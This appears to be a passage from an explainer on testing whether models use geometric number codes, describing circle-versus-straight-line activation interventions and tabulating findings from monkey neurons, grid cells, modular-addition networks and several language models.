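Interventions can test whether a model uses the shape of a code by moving activations along that shape. On a digit circle, 7 and 2 are opposite. Moving an activation halfway from 7 to 2 in a straight line takes it to the centre, where no digit has an advantage. Moving it round the edge takes it past 8, 9, 0 and 1. If the model uses the circle, its answer to 47 + 0 should change in that order along the edge and become uncertain on the straight path. If the answer depends only on how far the activation has moved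 from its starting point, the two paths should disrupt it by similar amounts. For comparison, experimenters should use directions in which the activations vary as much as they do along the shape, not random ones.

The table sets out the main cases by these standards. The sizes of the results in the last column can't be compared, because the experimenters measured different things.

| Case | Code reported | Evidence for the shape | Result of intervening |
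|---|---|---|---|
| Number neurons in monkeys | Peaks on a compressed scale | Tuning curves nearly symmetrical on a logarithmic axis | Not tested; neurons fired less for their preferred number on error trials |
| Grid cells in rats | One torus per module | Count of loops and cavities, also during sleep | Not tested |
| Modular addition networks | Circles at a few frequencies | Fourier spectrum; wave formulas that fit the neurons | Worse than guessing without the circles, slightly better with nothing else |
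| Addition in GPT-J | Helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Fit that extends to omitted numbers | Fitted helix had 86 per cent of the real activation's effect |
| Size of numbers in Mistral 7B | Logarithmic line | Linear probe for log₂ n; distances between numbers | Answer increased in 73 per cent of sums |
| Digits in Llama 3 8B | One circle per digit | Circular probes recovered 91 per cent of numbers | Exactly the predicted answer in 10 to 15 per cent of cases |
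| Character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Curve in six dimensions | PCA of averages; ten overlapping features | Changing the six dimensions altered the line break in one prompt |
| Weekdays and months in Llama 3.1 8B | Circle for the cycle | Probes at the weekday's own token | Result of "six months after August" became 14 in an ordinary sum |
| Number embeddings in an LSTM | Peak at period 10 | Fourier spectrum | Not tested; a linear classifier couldn't read the last digit |
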